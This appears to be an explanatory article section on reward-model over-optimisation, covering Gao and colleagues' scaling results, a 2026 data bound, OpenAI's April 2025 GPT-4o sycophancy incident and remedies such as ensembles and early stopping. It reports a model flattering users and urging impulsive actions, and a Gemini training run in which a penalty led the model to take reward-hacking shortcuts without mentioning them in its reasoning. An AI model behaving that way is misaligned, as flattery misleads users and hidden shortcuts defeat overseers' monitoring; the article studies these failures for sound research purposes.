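The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The derivative of the gold score is 1 − 0.5d, which is zero at d = 2. The gold score therefore peaks at 1, with a KL divergence of 4, or roughly the best of 147 answers. For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. The derivative is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1. The gold score therefore peaks at 1.36, with d = 2.72 and a KL divergence of 7.4.

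| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 36 | −3.00 | 0.62 |

These coefficients are invented, but reinforcement learning did need more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve the answers, and also more to make them worse. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

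Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall.

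Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. They think β mainly measures such failures, though they did not test this explanation separately.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. In the example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

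More comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the loss on unseen comparisons at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50%, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on unseen comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

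The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that much more capable models might exploit a proxy in ways that these policies could not.

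### A rule for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

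The derivation treats the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers would suit a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared answers are worth considering. A limit on the KL divergence restricts the choice in a similar way, because selecting from more answers moves the policy further from where it began. Together these give an upper bound:

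improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. They prove a bound of the same form for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose p is 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 3.26σ. With a million it is 4.45σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the bound by only 37%.

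To test the rule, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of answers.

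For the smallest proxy, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. For the smallest proxy, √M explained only 80.3% of the variation and M 57.1%, so the peaks clearly don't grow in proportion to either.

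The results also held under exponential tilting, which applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty but only reweights existing answers. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

Gao and colleagues described a peak for each proxy. The new rule helps decide how far to optimise, because it implies that the limit on KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.69 more KL divergence, which for best-of-N means choosing from about twice as many answers. A larger increase risks over-optimisation, while a smaller one wastes some of the data. The rule doesn't describe the decline past the peak, because the bound concerns the best policy that the data allow, which would not be optimised past the peak.

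### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

Real labels can favour the wrong answers. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out this second source of over-optimisation, because the gold model's labels were right by definition. Such wrong labels may have contributed to a well-known failure in ChatGPT.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. By the following Sunday, the company recognised that the model had become sycophantic, meaning too flattering and too ready to agree. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

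OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail about the training. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory.

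How these changes produced the flattery is less certain. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account reports results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered.

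The explanation is plausible, because a small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 3. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 2 to 1.9. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 2.2 to 2.

OpenAI tested the update offline on fixed sets of prompts before releasing it. The results were generally good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response.

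The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so this one partly measured the approval that the update had trained the model to earn.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It planned to offer an early trial to users willing to give direct feedback, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and use feedback in a way that favours long-term satisfaction.

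### Flattery in the labels

OpenAI has observed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it did not support this with an experiment. Anthropic's 2022 reward models showed a similar tendency, scoring a fluent but wrong answer well above an honest "I don't know".

Thumbs ratings have another weakness, because the person rating an answer is also the person it flatters. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had less reason to enjoy a compliment. Users also rate an answer soon after reading it, before they find out whether the advice was good.

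A larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but if users do reward flattery, either change would only make the reward model reproduce that preference more faithfully.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Penalising the unwanted behaviour may seem an obvious solution. But training then favours whatever avoids the penalty, including better concealment.

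Google came across an example by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. It was a small run, and no released model came from it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

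- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

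Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut can teach it to take the shortcut silently. Suppose a shortcut always passes the test and earns 1, while an honest attempt passes half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A penalty of 1 for mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward for an open shortcut to 0, but a silent one still earns 1, the highest of the three. If the penalty applied to taking the shortcut, both kinds would earn 0 and honest attempts would earn the most, but this requires a reliable way to detect shortcuts that the model does not mention.

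Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple environments that penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output. The model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, even though the reasoning was not penalised and the cheating was relevant to the task. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

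### How well the remedies work

A stronger KL penalty is the most familiar protection against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Its effect was the same as stopping earlier, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty is still convenient because a strong enough one makes the policy settle at some distance, so nobody has to choose when to stop.

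A penalty also cannot correct the direction of training. In the example where the reward model wrongly scores answer C at 4, raising β from 1 to 4 reduces C's final probability from 81% to 44%. The average correct score rises from 0.38 to 0.89, which is still below the policy's starting average of 1.05.

Larger reward models help, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that they are not always feasible, because each must start from a large pretrained language model. An alternative is an ensemble of smaller reward models. Suppose one of five models gives C a score of 4 and the other four correctly give it 0. The average is 0.8, and training on that average at β = 1 gives C a probability of 15% instead of 81%. Using the lowest of the five scores would remove the error.

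Averaging several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Five models fitted to the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably all overrate flattery, and so would their average. Averaging five models eliminated the failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room environment, but language models are a harder case. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but don't eliminate it.

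Fresh comparisons address the errors the policy is currently exploiting. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, retraining the reward model once, halfway through, would raise the final score from 1.36 to 2.30. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each stage can be added together. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

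The direct evidence is less precise, but in Anthropic's test, mixing in fresh comparisons led to a clearly better policy than using the same number of old ones. But new labels help only if the people giving them recognise the fault, so more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery would not have corrected it.

Early stopping requires no extra training and can prevent large drops in performance. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to write stories from the verdicts of a judge that reasoned before giving them. Its rating from the separate reference judge peaked at 803 Elo points and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On that scale, the best version would beat the last one about 85% of the time. By then, a policy trained on an untrained judge's verdicts had a higher rating, at 542.

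It is hard to know when to stop training, because the score used for training doesn't show where the peak is. Raychev and colleagues could find it because they had a second judge and saved stories every ten steps. A developer needs a comparable check, such as regular human comparisons of saved versions. Gao and colleagues found that the peak hardly moved with policy size, so a cheaper approach might be to locate it with a small policy and stop a larger one at the same KL divergence. This would apply only to the same reward model and training method, and the evidence comes from just two policy sizes.
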